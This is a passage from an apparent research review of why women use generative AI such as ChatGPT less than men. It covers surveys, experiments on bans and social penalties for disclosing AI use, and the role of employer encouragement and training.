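Danish women were about as optimistic as men about what ChatGPT could do. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers which of six typical tasks ChatGPT could help an average worker in their occupation do in half the time. Men chose 38% of the tasks and women 37%. However, women were uncertain or very uncertain about their answers for 59% of the tasks, compared with 48% for men.

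That uncertainty explains little of the gap in use. In *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) found that the gap stayed the same after they accounted for workers' estimates of the time savings. Accounting for workers' uncertainty reduced the gap by only one point, from 16 to 15.

Women didn't plan to use ChatGPT in the next two weeks for 60% of the tasks in which they believed it could halve their own time, compared with 53% for men. When the researchers asked these workers why, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% feared becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Women cited the need for training more often than men did (45% of women gave this reason), while men more often cited employer restrictions and confidential data.

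Workers can try ChatGPT without a course because it takes plain-language requests. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that part of workers' stated need for training reflects reluctance to try it. Workers who had used ChatGPT were 28% less likely to say they needed training. But 13% of those who had used it and thought it could halve their working time still wanted training before using it on the job. They may have wanted to know how to check its answers or which information they were allowed to enter.

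Women's actions didn't fully match their answers. The researchers offered everyone free information sheets on using ChatGPT in their own occupation. About 55% signed up and 18% opened the material, but men were more likely than women to sign up. If women mainly lacked information, they should have signed up at least as often as men. They may have wanted a colleague's help or paid time to practice, which the sheets didn't provide.

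The list of reasons also left out concerns about ChatGPT's energy use and its effects on society. Workers could choose training, restrictions, confidentiality, less enjoyment of their work, fear of being replaced, fear of dependence or "other". A woman who avoided ChatGPT because of those broader concerns could only choose "other". The results therefore show that fear for one's own job was rarely the obstacle, but they can't show whether broader concerns were.

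### An experiment that changed beliefs but not use

Humlum and Vestergaard also tested whether better information leads to more use. They showed a randomly chosen group of workers expert ratings of the time savings in each of the workers' six tasks, alongside the workers' own estimates and a short explanation. The other workers saw only a summary of their own answers. Two weeks later, the researchers asked both groups whether they had used ChatGPT.

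The information moved workers' estimates 15% of the way toward the experts' ratings, and more than half of that change remained after two weeks. Workers who received it were no more likely to have used ChatGPT. At first, women's estimates moved 22% of the way, compared with 9% for men, and women became more likely to say they would use ChatGPT. After two weeks, the shift in women's estimates had shrunk to 8%, and the information had no clear effect on their use of ChatGPT.

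Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that obstacles such as employer restrictions and lack of training keep workers from acting on their beliefs. That may be right, but the experiment was a weak test of whether beliefs matter. A worker might think ChatGPT could halve the time for only one of the six tasks when the experts say four. That estimate is 50 percentage points too low, and the information raises it by about 7.5 points. In the survey, a 10-point higher estimate went with only about a 2-point higher intention to use ChatGPT. Even if that relationship is entirely causal, the worker's intention would rise by about 1.5 points, too little to detect reliably.

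The experiment shows that a single message about time savings won't noticeably reduce the gender gap. It provides little evidence about the effect of months of practice, which could change what workers believe and how comfortable they feel.

### Giving men and women the same access

Two experiments in Kenya found that women use AI less than men even with equal access. In one, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*) recruited 640 entrepreneurs and gave a random group access to an AI business adviser through WhatsApp. Women were 14% less likely than men to ask it for advice. In the other, researchers offered more than 17,000 Facebook users the chance to try ChatGPT. Women were 12% or 13% less likely to use it, depending on the version of the study.

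The WhatsApp result is more informative about skill. Participants could ask for advice in WhatsApp without opening an account with an AI company or learning new software. If difficulty with unfamiliar software were the main obstacle, most of the gap should have disappeared. Women may still have doubted that the advice would be useful, or had less time to ask for it.

In the Facebook experiment, people who ignored the unexpected offer may have distrusted the offer rather than the AI, and women may have more reason to be careful with strangers on social media. Neither experiment equalized men's and women's other circumstances, such as the cost of mobile data or the hours they spend caring for children. The experiments therefore don't show whether knowledge, concern or something else accounts for the remaining gaps.

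### Concern about AI's effects on society

Fabian Stephany and Jedrzej Duszynski, the two researchers behind *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, think that explanations based on skill and confidence leave out women's judgment of AI's harms. They used a government survey of 9,172 British adults, about half from 2023 and half from 2024. In their main results, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The detailed table for 2024 gives slightly lower rates:

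| Risk that respondents saw in AI | Men's weekly personal use | Women's weekly personal use | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents, whatever their concerns | 20.4% | 14.7% | 5.7 |
| Mental health | 33.4% | 13.9% | 19.5 |
| Data privacy | 21.0% | 11.8% | 9.2 |
| Climate | 27.8% | 18.7% | 9.1 |
| Loss of jobs | 18.7% | 11.9% | 6.9 |
| Disinformation | 16.0% | 12.4% | 3.6 |
| Lack of accountability | 17.1% | 15.2% | 1.9 |

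As Stephany and Duszynski emphasize, some of the gender gaps among worried people were much wider than average. But concern didn't always go with lower use by women. Women who worried about mental health used AI almost as much as women in general. The gap in that group was wide because the men in it used AI far more than other men. Perhaps some of these men were worried because they had noticed the effects of heavy use on themselves. Men and women who worried about the climate both used AI more than average. Among people worried about disinformation or accountability, the gap was narrower than in the whole sample.

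Concerns about data privacy and job losses fit the theory better. Women with these concerns used AI about 3 points less than women in general. Men concerned about privacy used it about as much as men in general, while use among men concerned about job losses was less than 2 points lower. This is consistent with women being more likely to act on such concerns.

The gap among people without a given concern can also be calculated from the table. Among the roughly three quarters of respondents who didn't name data privacy as a risk, about 20.3% of men and 15.6% of women used AI weekly, a gap of 4.7 points. Even if worry about privacy caused all of the difference in AI use between worried and unworried people, removing it would reduce the gap by only about a fifth, from 5.7 points to 4.7. Among people who didn't name job losses, the gap is 4.9 points. Women may have concerns that the survey didn't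 record, and several concerns together could matter more than any one of them.

The gender gap is 45.7 points among people who worry about mental health and know a lot about AI. This is the largest gap among dozens of such combinations in the paper, some of which contain little more than 50 people. In a group of 60, half of them women, the margin of error on the gender gap could be as much as 25 points. The largest result from so many small groups will usually overstate the true difference.

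Stephany and Duszynski also trained statistical models to predict who used AI every week, with separate models for men and women in three age groups. An index of four concerns ranked second among the predictors for young women and fifth for young men. It ranked first for both sexes in the middle group, and first for women and second for men in the oldest. The models weren't very accurate: given one weekly user and one other person, they would pick out the user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A high ranking also doesn't show that concern lowers use, because a trait linked to higher use, like worry about mental health among men, can be just as good a predictor.

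### Why matched respondents cannot prove a cause

The British survey questioned different people each year, so it can't show what happens when a woman becomes more optimistic about AI. Stephany and Duszynski tried to approximate this by pairing people from 2023 with people from 2024 of the same sex and of similar age, education and occupation. They compared pairs in which the 2024 person was more optimistic about AI's effect on society with pairs in which both were equally optimistic. For each group, they measured the share of pairs in which the 2024 person used AI more.

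| Adults aged 18 to 35 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Same optimism | 14% | 22% |
| Higher optimism in 2024 | 34% | 38% |
| Same knowledge of AI | 18% | 19% |
| Higher knowledge of AI in 2024 | 31% | 46% |

Each pair consists of two different people, so the comparison doesn't track anyone becoming more optimistic. The second person may have been an optimist and a keen user since 2022. The comparison therefore shows mainly that optimists use AI more than pessimists of a similar background. They might use it because they are optimistic, or they might have become optimistic because it helped them. A job or a group of friends in which everyone uses AI could also lead to both optimism and use. Stephany and Duszynski acknowledge that matching people on age and education doesn't rule out these possibilities.

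The evidence that optimism matters more for women than for men is also weak. The researchers infer this because the rise with optimism was statistically significant only for women, but the increases of 20 points for women and 16 for men are too close to support that conclusion. The difference for knowledge is larger, with increases of 13 points for women and 27 for men. If that difference is real, teaching young people about AI could widen the gap.

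Between the two British surveys, the gender gap in weekly AI use at work fell from 3.5 percentage points to 2.2, while the gap in personal use grew. Both gaps narrowed in relative terms. Women were 30% less likely than men to use AI weekly at work in the first survey and 14% less likely in the second. For personal use, the difference fell from 32% to 28%.

General disapproval of AI should reduce both work and personal use, so it doesn't easily explain why women caught up faster at work. People may have less choice at work, where a woman who never uses a chatbot at home might use one because her team does. If so, concern about AI's effects on society would matter less for the gap at work than for the gap in personal use, which is the main subject of this research.

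### Dislike of uncertainty

Sophie Borwein and Beatrice Magistro offer a more specific explanation, that women are less willing to accept uncertain outcomes. With three colleagues, they surveyed about 3,000 Americans and Canadians. To measure attitudes to risk, they asked people to choose between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options average $1,000, so choosing the guaranteed payment indicates risk aversion.

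Respondents also rated whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits on a scale from 0 to 10. Women's ratings were about 11% higher than men's, according to Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026). Women were 6 or 7 percentage points more likely than men to say they didn't know what the benefits of AI are.

*Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, describes a survey experiment that varied how likely AI was to create jobs. When the gains were certain, men and women supported AI equally. As they became less certain, women's support for companies adopting AI fell more sharply than men's, and women's support for government intervention rose. Because the researchers controlled how certain the gains were, the experiment gives better evidence of a cause than a comparison of worried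 and unworried people would.

The researchers say women's and men's attitudes differ because women are more averse to risk in general and more exposed to harms from AI, such as losing their jobs. Exposure can't be the only reason, since Fortune reports that women saw AI as riskier than men did, both in jobs likely to benefit from it and in jobs at risk of automation.

These results are about whether people support companies adopting AI, not whether they use it themselves. If a company replaces its call center with AI, the staff may lose their jobs, but an employee who tries a chatbot for ten minutes can stop. Risk aversion seems more relevant when a mistake could do serious harm, such as a false figure in a report to a client. Danish women cited worries about correctness more than men did when explaining why they would gain less from ChatGPT than the average worker.

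Surveys of anxiety about AI have had mixed results. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* (2025) found that women were more anxious about AI than men, viewed it less positively, rated their knowledge of it lower and used it less. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (2025) measured several kinds of anxiety separately in about 1,150 participants. Women scored higher on general distrust of technology and on fear of machines turning against people, but men were more anxious about being replaced at work and about interacting with AI. Women were more interested in learning about AI. All of these differences were small, at about 0.1 to 0.2 points, whereas scores within each sex typically varied by about one point. Together with the American household survey, these results suggest that fear for one's own job is not the main reason women use AI less.

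### Attitudes in 2026

American women remain much more negative about AI than men, even though nearly as many of them now use chatbots. Pew Research Center asked about both in its February 2026 survey:

| Answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI will affect me positively over the next 20 years | 29% | 17% |
| AI will affect me negatively | 27% | 33% |
| AI will affect society positively | 22% | 11% |
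| AI will affect society negatively | 36% | 43% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 58% | 68% |
| I have heard a lot about chatbots | 48% | 38% |
| I am extremely or very confident using chatbots | 22% | 15% |
| Chatbots help my productivity | 35% | 25% |

American men were only 3 points more likely than women to have used a chatbot at all, so women's lower confidence and greater pessimism didn't keep many of them from trying one. These attitudes might still affect how often women use chatbots, since the gaps in high confidence and daily use are both 7 points. But confidence could just as well result from daily practice.

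The answers on productivity suggest another reason. Assuming that only users said chatbots help their productivity, about 70% of male users and 53% of female users said so. People who get little from a tool have little reason to use it every day, even if they understand and trust it. Men may report more benefit because they are more skilled with the tools, their work is better suited to AI, or they more readily credit it with saving time. The Danish women expected about the same time savings as men, which makes it less likely that women's work offers fewer opportunities to benefit, at least in exposed occupations.

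### A deficit to correct or a reasonable response?

Researchers disagree about whether women's lower use is a problem to fix. Aldasoro and colleagues largely treat it as one. They argue that if AI raises productivity and pay, men's greater use could widen the gender pay gap, so governments should promote AI skills and stronger privacy rules. Stephany and Duszynski object to treating men's use as the standard. They argue that people can reasonably hesitate to use AI until its documented harms, including leaks of private data, biased answers and misinformation, are addressed. They don't reject training, but they also want AI to be safer and more accountable.

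The Danish survey offers good support for calling women's hesitation to use generative AI a deficit. Many of the women surveyed already believed that ChatGPT could halve the time they spent on a task. Their most common reason for not using it was that they needed training, and few cited fear of the technology. Calling their hesitation good judgment doesn't help women who want to use the tool but don't know how.

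Avoiding AI is also a poor way to reduce many of its harms to society. An office worker who gives up ChatGPT has almost no effect on data centers' electricity use or the spread of false information, but she loses all the time it saved her. Supporting regulation would probably do more to reduce these harms.

Some risks, however, are personal, and workers can avoid them by not using the tool. Someone who keeps a patient's notes out of public chatbots can't leak them that way, and a lawyer who writes her own brief won't file a citation that AI made up. People may also decline to take part in something they consider harmful, even when their own contribution is tiny, as many vegetarians do. Humlum and Vestergaard found that women's planned use of ChatGPT matched their estimates of its time savings slightly better than men's did, so some of men's extra use may be on tasks where it helps little.

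*The GenAI gender gap in higher education* (2026) applies a similar argument to students. Treating men's habits as the norm and women's caution as a problem could encourage everyone to use AI uncritically, so teachers should discuss the concerns with all students and also teach them to use the tools. This approach would help at work too, where men who trust AI too much may need training as much as women who avoid it.

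The disagreement depends largely on whether most women who don't use AI would become regular users if they knew the tools well. If so, their low use is mainly due to a lack of experience; otherwise, it is closer to a considered choice. None of these studies followed women through enough training to find out. The evidence from work somewhat favors a lack of experience, because workers cited training so often and the gap in Britain narrowed faster at work. But the Danish questionnaire gave people little opportunity to object to AI's effects on society, and the British survey mostly measured concerns rather than people's reasons for not using AI.

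## Rules about cheating and penalties for being seen to use AI

Some people who expect generative AI to help them still avoid it, because a rule forbids it or because of what others might think. Either reason could widen the gender gap. Women may be more likely than men to obey a ban, or to read an unclear rule as a ban. They may also expect or receive a larger social penalty for using AI. There is good evidence that people are penalized for using AI, especially by evaluators who don't use it. There is considerably weaker evidence that the penalty is larger for women, or that it explains much of their lower use.

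### A ban in a Norwegian classroom

*Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* (Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson, 2024) provides the clearest test of how men and women respond to rules. It draws on a survey of 595 students at the NHH Norwegian School of Economics between November 2023 and April 2024. About 76% of the men and 61% of the women said they used generative AI at least occasionally. When asked whether using ChatGPT to help with course assignments is cheating, 64% of men and 50% of women said it isn't.

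The researchers then asked the students to imagine an eight-week course on environmental policy. In one version, the professor explicitly allowed ChatGPT during coursework, and in the other the professor explicitly forbade it. Each student saw one version, chosen at random. These are the shares who said they would be likely or very likely to use ChatGPT throughout the course:

| Professor's rule | Men | Women | Gap in points |
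|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT allowed | 87.3% | 82.8% | 4.5 |
| ChatGPT forbidden | 66.7% | 45.6% | 21.1 |

The ban lowered men's intended use of AI by about 21 points and women's by 37. The 4.5-point gap between men and women under the permissive rule could be due to chance. The ban widened that gap by 16.6 points, which probably isn't due to chance, but the margin of error is about 14 points if half of each sex saw each version. Women very likely respond more strongly to a ban, but how much more is uncertain.

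Women with the highest admission grades responded most to the professor's rule. They planned to use ChatGPT as much as men when the professor allowed it, and largely gave it up when the professor didn't. This result is less certain than the main one because only 145 women reported a valid grade. Dividing them into five grade groups and two versions of the rule leaves about 15 women in each cell, so a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 25 points. Carvajal and colleagues also hadn't planned the comparison by grade.

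Attitudes to AI don't seem to explain women's stronger response, which stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for students' background, enjoyment of the tools, experience with them and views on cheating. They suggest that women may be more inclined to follow rules and to trust the professor's advice.

None of the students saw a version in which the professor said nothing, so the experiment didn't test an unclear rule, and the evidence on unclear rules is indirect. NHH had no policy on AI until it published guidelines in December 2023. Among students surveyed before then, men were more likely than women to use AI "all the time", but this gap was gone among those surveyed afterwards. Carvajal and colleagues think some students had taken the lack of a rule to mean that AI was unwelcome. But the later group was smaller and was made up of different students, and men in both groups were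 more likely to pay for a subscription.

### From a professor's rule to an employer's

Random assignment makes it fairly safe to conclude that the ban caused the difference in students' answers, but those answers may not match what students would actually do. A student risks nothing by ticking "likely" under a ban, and women may be less willing than men to admit that they would break a rule, even in an anonymous survey.

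Work also differs from school in ways that could change the result. Professors ban ChatGPT to keep assessment fair, while employers more often ban it to protect confidential data. Employers can also monitor company computers and dismiss people, which might deter men who would ignore a professor's ban. The NHH students were also unusually keen on AI, with a rate of use near the top of all Norwegian degree programs.

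In the Danish survey, men cited employer restrictions more often than women did as a reason not to use ChatGPT. This gives some reason to doubt that women are more likely than men to obey bans, although the men may have worked for stricter employers.

Bans could still widen the gender gap considerably if they were common. If a quarter of workers faced one and reacted as the students did, the gap across the workforce would be about 4 points wider than without any bans (0.25 × 16.6). That increase is as large as the average gap in the seven-country survey of 2025 and 2026. Much of it would come from men breaking the rules. An employer could close that gap by enforcing the ban, but this would lower men's use without raising women's.

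### Engineers who rated identical code

The best-known evidence of a social penalty comes from Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu, who studied nearly 29,000 software engineers at a large technology company. HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’* lists their universities as Peking University and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University.

The company had installed the same AI coding assistant on every engineer's computer. After a year, 43% of the men and 31% of the women had used it at least once, according to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025). Women were therefore 28% less likely than men to have used it, close to the 26% gap in the Danish comparison of similar workers. Among those who used it, men typically sent 327 prompts and women 222. These figures come from employer records, which most research on the gender gap lacks, but they exclude any use of outside chatbots.

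To find out whether engineers had reason to worry about their reputations, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,026 of them, half of them women. Everyone reviewed the same Python code. At random, the description said that a man or a woman had written it, and that the author had or hadn't used AI. The reviewers then rated the author's competence on an 11-point scale. The averages below follow from the figures that Çıtak reports:

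| Supposed author | Without AI | With AI | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 7.0 | 6.6 | 0.41 |
| Woman | 6.6 | 5.8 | 0.83 |

Reviewers' ratings were 9% lower overall when the coder had used AI, with a drop of 6% for men and 13% for women. They rated a man who had used AI about the same as a woman who had written the code on her own.

Ratings of the code itself barely changed, at 7.02 without AI and 6.90 with it. LeadDev describes the 9% drop as a lower rating of the code, but the drop was in ratings of the author's competence. It isn't necessarily prejudice, because code partly written by AI is weaker evidence of the author's skill, and a sensible reviewer might move their rating toward the average. This could justify a larger drop for women only if AI had done more of their work. Reviewers did seem to believe it had, since they credited female AI users with 35% of the work and male AI users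 with 40%, but accounting for that belief didn't remove the gender difference in competence ratings.

Nearly all of the penalty came from engineers who had never adopted the assistant. They rated AI users 0.90 points lower, while engineers who used it did not rate AI users significantly differently. Men who didn't use it were harshest toward women who did, rating them 1.79 points lower than women who had worked without AI.

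### Similar penalties outside software

Other experiments have found the same kind of penalty in other occupations. The most thorough are by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, who ran four experiments with more than 4,400 people, according to PsyPost. Their research poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes three:

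- Employees expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source.
- Evaluators did judge AI users more harshly on all three traits, compared both with people who had other help and with people who had none.
- In a hiring task with real incentives, people who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire candidates who did.

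Asking for any kind of help can look like weakness, but the comparison with other kinds of help shows that people are penalized more for using AI.

Readers also rate writers lower when they disclose AI use. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025) reports 990 judgments from 261 people. Disclosure generally lowered the writer's perceived competence, trustworthiness and likability. The decline was steepest for social and personal messages, so disclosing AI use probably hurts the writer's image more in a condolence note than in a report. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, had 961 American knowledge workers judge identical written work. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague who had disclosed using AI.

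The consequences may go beyond low ratings. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that employees give less help to colleagues who work with AI because they see those colleagues as dependent on it.

These experiments probably overstate the penalty people face in established teams. The evaluators know almost nothing about the person except the work and the label, while a manager has often seen years of someone's work. The penalty may matter most for people whom evaluators don't know, such as new hires and job applicants.

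### Is the penalty larger for women?

In the code-rating experiment, which is the main support for this claim, women lost 0.83 points and men 0.41, a difference of 0.42. A rough calculation from the published test results puts the margin of error on that difference at about 0.5 points, so chance could explain it. The very large penalty that male non-users gave female AI users is hard to attribute to chance alone, but it is the most extreme result among several subgroups, so it probably overstates the true penalty.

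A test of CVs also found that reviewers judged a woman more harshly than a man, but it can't isolate a penalty for using AI. Zehra Chatoo, a former strategist at Meta, used AI to produce identical CVs for an "Emily Clarke" and a "James Clarke", and told reviewers that AI had helped. Fortune reports that reviewers were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness than James's, and twice as likely to doubt her competence. The test had no pair of CVs that reviewers believed to be free of AI, so they might have doubted Emily more than James anyway. The engineers rated women lower than men even when neither had used AI.

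In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people assessed advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The doctor's demographic traits made little difference.

The penalty may depend on the job as well as the worker's sex. *Judging AI at Work*, presented at a conference in August 2026, describes a study in which people read mock performance reviews of male and female IT managers and social media managers. In a pretest, people thought men in male-dominated jobs deserved more pay and promotion if they used AI to generate content. They were more likely to think that women in IT had an unfair advantage, both when the women used AI to generate content and when they didn't use it at all. If the full study confirms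 this, some women will attract suspicion whether or not they use AI. Pretests are usually small, though, so this result shouldn't carry much weight yet.

### Does the penalty reduce use?

People could respond to a penalty by using AI less, or by using it and keeping quiet. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one person says, "I don't tend to tell people I use AI for my emails". People who keep quiet still benefit from the tool, but a survey might miss their use.

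The best evidence that being seen to use AI deters people from using it comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026). Almog hired 450 American freelancers to label blurred photographs. The workers chose from 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck", then saw an AI suggestion that was right 85% of the time and could switch to it if it differed from their choice. Almog told them that a human resources specialist would review their results and help decide who got another job at twice the pay. For a random third of workers, the specialist saw only their accuracy. For the others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

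Workers whose reliance on AI was visible changed their answers on 26.2% of the images, compared with 30.5% for the rest. This lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. They relied on the AI less even though they knew that the specialist evaluating them had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI. Telling some of them that the specialist already knew of their good track record made no difference.

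The workers had reason to worry about being seen to rely on AI. When Almog later paid some of them to pick out the most accurate colleagues, they marked people down for relying on it. They marked a colleague down slightly more for taking three extra AI suggestions than for giving one wrong answer.

The experiment supports the claim that a penalty lowers use, but the AI in it classified photographs, and accepting its answer is quite different from asking a chatbot to draft a report. The effect on generative AI could be larger, because observers have more reason to suspect laziness, or smaller, because users can edit the output and pass it off as their own.

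Almog's experiment doesn't show that the penalty causes the gender gap. A fear that lowers men's and women's use equally leaves the gap in points unchanged, and Almog found no evidence that women reacted more strongly than men. That null result is weak because only about a third of the workers were men, which puts the margin of error on the difference between the sexes at around 6 points, more than the overall effect of 4.3 points. Women could have reacted twice as strongly as men without the experiment detecting it.

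Gai, Hou and Tu tested the link to the gender gap more directly by surveying 919 engineers. They asked how strongly the engineers agreed that their manager would think less of their coding ability if they used AI. Of those who expected almost no penalty, 61% used the assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Women expected a slightly larger penalty than men, averaging 1.96 on a 7-point scale compared with 1.75 for men. Most engineers of both sexes expected hardly any penalty.

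A difference that small can't explain much of the gender gap. In the researchers' model, each extra point of expected penalty goes with 24% lower odds of using the assistant, so women's extra 0.21 points would lower their odds by about 5%. If half of engineers use the assistant, that is a little over 1 percentage point, compared with a 12-point gender gap in the company's usage records. The upper end of the researchers' estimate implies only about 3 points. Fear may play a larger role than this suggests, because one survey question is a crude measure of it. But the link may not be causal, because engineers who don't use AI think less of those who do and may assume that their managers agree.

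### What happens when everyone uses AI

If non-users impose most of the penalty, it should fade as more people use AI. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* reports that Reif and colleagues found no penalty among evaluators who often used AI, and a smaller one when AI suited the task. Nakano's team likewise found that people who knew more about AI were more tolerant of writers who used it.

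*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft. In October and November 2025, 447 of the company's software engineers, about 98% of whom used AI to write code, reviewed four pieces of code. Each piece came with a junior or senior job title for its author and a sentence saying whether the author had used AI.

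The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the author's competence (−0.03 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). The researchers calculate that a penalty as large as the one Gai, Hou and Tu found would have been about −0.28. The reviewers did respond to a different label, rating authors with a junior title as less competent for the same code.

This is the strongest evidence that the penalty can vanish, but some engineers may have missed the AI label. The label appeared in the message describing the code, while the author's title also appeared at the top of the page. In optional written feedback, engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 comments on code with the label and 7 of 236 comments on code without it, so at least some had noticed. If only half noticed, a true penalty of −0.28 would show up as −0.14, barely outside the interval. Microsoft also sells AI coding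 tools, and its staff may be unusually reluctant to think badly of people who use them. Butler and colleagues gave the code authors gender-neutral names, so their study can't show whether women would still face a penalty.

The penalty may fade more slowly elsewhere. People who already approve of AI are more likely to start using it, so a skeptic whose employer requires it may still think less of colleagues who rely on it. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use lowered trust even among people who like technology, though by a little less (University of Arizona, *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, 2025). In the study of family doctors, younger people penalized AI use more than older people did, even though the young use AI more. Fewer than half of American workers use generative AI for their jobs, so in most occupations many evaluators still don't use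 it.

### Is there now a penalty for not using AI?

There is also pressure to use AI and to speak well of it. Axios' *Women are getting less recognition than men for using AI* (2026) reports that many employers now say they value AI ability above other skills, and the Norwegian researchers found that managers gave women with top grades higher ratings if the women had AI skills. A lecturer quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* wouldn't tell colleagues about a failed experiment with AI because they "are in love with AI" and won't hear anything against it.

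An employer can want staff with AI skills and still think less of a worker who uses AI on a particular task, because they feel the worker deserves less credit for the result. A worker could lose out both for listing no AI skills on a CV and for admitting that AI helped with a report. Women would be worse off on both counts if they use AI less and get less credit when they do, as Lean In found.

The Microsoft experiment also tests for a penalty on work done without AI, because half of the code came with a statement that its author hadn't used any. Engineers rated those authors no lower, even though almost everyone at the company used AI. That result concerns single pieces of code in late 2025. A manager might take a different view of someone who refuses to use AI at all, especially if the company has told its staff to use it.

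## Employer encouragement, tools and training

Workers are far more likely to use generative AI if their employer encourages them to, and women are somewhat less likely than men to report such encouragement. This difference probably explains part of the gender gap in use, but not most of it. In a Danish survey from late 2024, a large gap remained between men and women in the same occupation whose employers took the same position on AI. But the gap was much smaller where employers encouraged use, so employers may be able to narrow it.

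### How an employer's decisions can create a gap

Employers decide who gets a license, who hears from a manager that AI is welcome, who gets training, and whose work is too sensitive for a chatbot. These decisions can produce a gender gap even if men and women respond to them in the same way. The gap equals the difference between the shares of men and women who get support, multiplied by the effect of support on use. If support raises use from 20% to 60%, and a company gives it to 50% of its men and 35% of its women, the gap is 6 percentage points (0.15 × 40).

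Managers can give men more access to AI tools without intending to. A company might give its first licenses to employees who ask for them or to its technical teams, and in many companies either approach would favor men.

A gap can also arise when everyone gets the same support but it raises men's use more than women's. If support raised men's use from 20% to 60% and women's from 20% to 52%, giving it to everyone would create an 8-point gap. Spreading support more evenly would fix a gap caused by unequal support, but it would not fix this one.

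### Which kinds of support go with more use

In their 2026 survey of seven countries, Bick and colleagues asked employees whether their employer encouraged them to use AI, provided AI tools or offered training. Tools meant either a license for an existing product or a system built for the employer. Of the employees with none of this support, 10% used generative AI for their jobs. The share was 21% among those with only tools and 47% among those with only encouragement. Training didn't predict higher use once the researchers accounted for encouragement and tools.

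Their regression also controls for country, age, education, sex, occupation, industry and workplace size. These traits alone explain at most 19% of the variation in AI use in any country, but adding encouragement raises that to at least 42%. Employees also used AI more if their employers rewarded good performance and dealt with poor performance, but this link disappeared after the researchers accounted for the three kinds of support. Pressure to perform therefore doesn't seem enough by itself to make people take up AI.

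None of these controls can show that encouragement causes use. Employers may encourage AI most where it is already useful, and keen users may be more likely to notice the encouragement. Respondents also report both encouragement and use themselves, so those enthusiastic about AI might overstate both.

The later Danish survey deals with some of these problems. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, analyze answers from about 25,000 workers in late 2024, in the same 11 exposed occupations as their first survey. About 43% said their employer encouraged the use of AI chatbots, 21% said it allowed them and 6% said it banned them. The rest had no policy or didn't know of one. Among workers of similar age and experience in the same occupation, these are the shares who had ever used a chatbot for work:

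| Support from the employer | Had used a chatbot for work |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Company chatbot only | 57% |
| Training only | 69% |
| Encouragement only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

The pattern held when the researchers used coworkers' reports of the employer's policy instead of the worker's own, so it doesn't arise only because keen users are more likely to notice encouragement. Within an occupation, a company's age, size, productivity and sector explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement. Many similar companies had different policies, which makes the comparison fairer. But the survey can't rule out that enthusiastic managers both encourage AI use and hire people who like AI, as some might.

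Training was associated with much higher use in Denmark but not in the seven-country survey, perhaps because the two studies measured training differently. The Danish researchers counted workers who had taken a course arranged by their employer, while Bick and colleagues asked whether the employer provided training. People who attend a course are probably more interested in AI than those who skip it, and they may first try a chatbot during the course.

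Danish users who had training but no encouragement from their employer reported smaller benefits from AI than users who were encouraged. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some of these courses are meant to prevent misuse rather than raise productivity. A short session on what not to enter into a chatbot could count as training in either survey.

### The gender gap under different policies

An earlier version of the Danish research gives results by gender. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that 83% of workers had used a chatbot for work where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% elsewhere. The second figure is higher than the 41% in the table because it includes workers who had a company chatbot or training without encouragement. The gap between men and women in the same occupation was 5 percentage points with encouragement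 and 11.9 without. Since women made up 56% of respondents, these figures imply roughly the following rates:

| Employer's policy | Men | Women | Gap in points | Women less likely by | Women's odds lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encouragement | 54% | 42% | 12 | 22% | 38% |
| Encouragement | 86% | 81% | 5 | 6% | 30% |

Women whose employers encouraged AI were much more likely to have used it than men whose employers didn't. Employer encouragement was therefore associated with a much larger difference in use than sex was.

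Some narrowing of the gap between women and men is almost inevitable when nearly everyone has tried a tool, so it helps to compare the odds too. Women's odds went only from 38% lower than men's to 30% lower. Encouragement seems to lead many people of both sexes to try the tools, but it does much less to change how likely a hesitant woman is to try them compared with a hesitant man.

The gap was even smaller, at 3.6 points, among workers who had taken training arranged by their employer. The gap in daily use was also narrower in this group. But encouragement alone may widen the gap in frequent use, according to Humlum and Vestergaard.

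A wider gender gap in daily use may only reflect higher use overall, as with the wide gap among young Germans. Daily use was 8% without employer encouragement and 21% with it. If women were about 28% less likely than men to use chatbots daily in both cases, as they were across all workplaces, the gap would grow from about 3 percentage points to 7. An employer that counts only how many staff have ever used AI would see that gender gap narrow but miss the growing gap in daily use.

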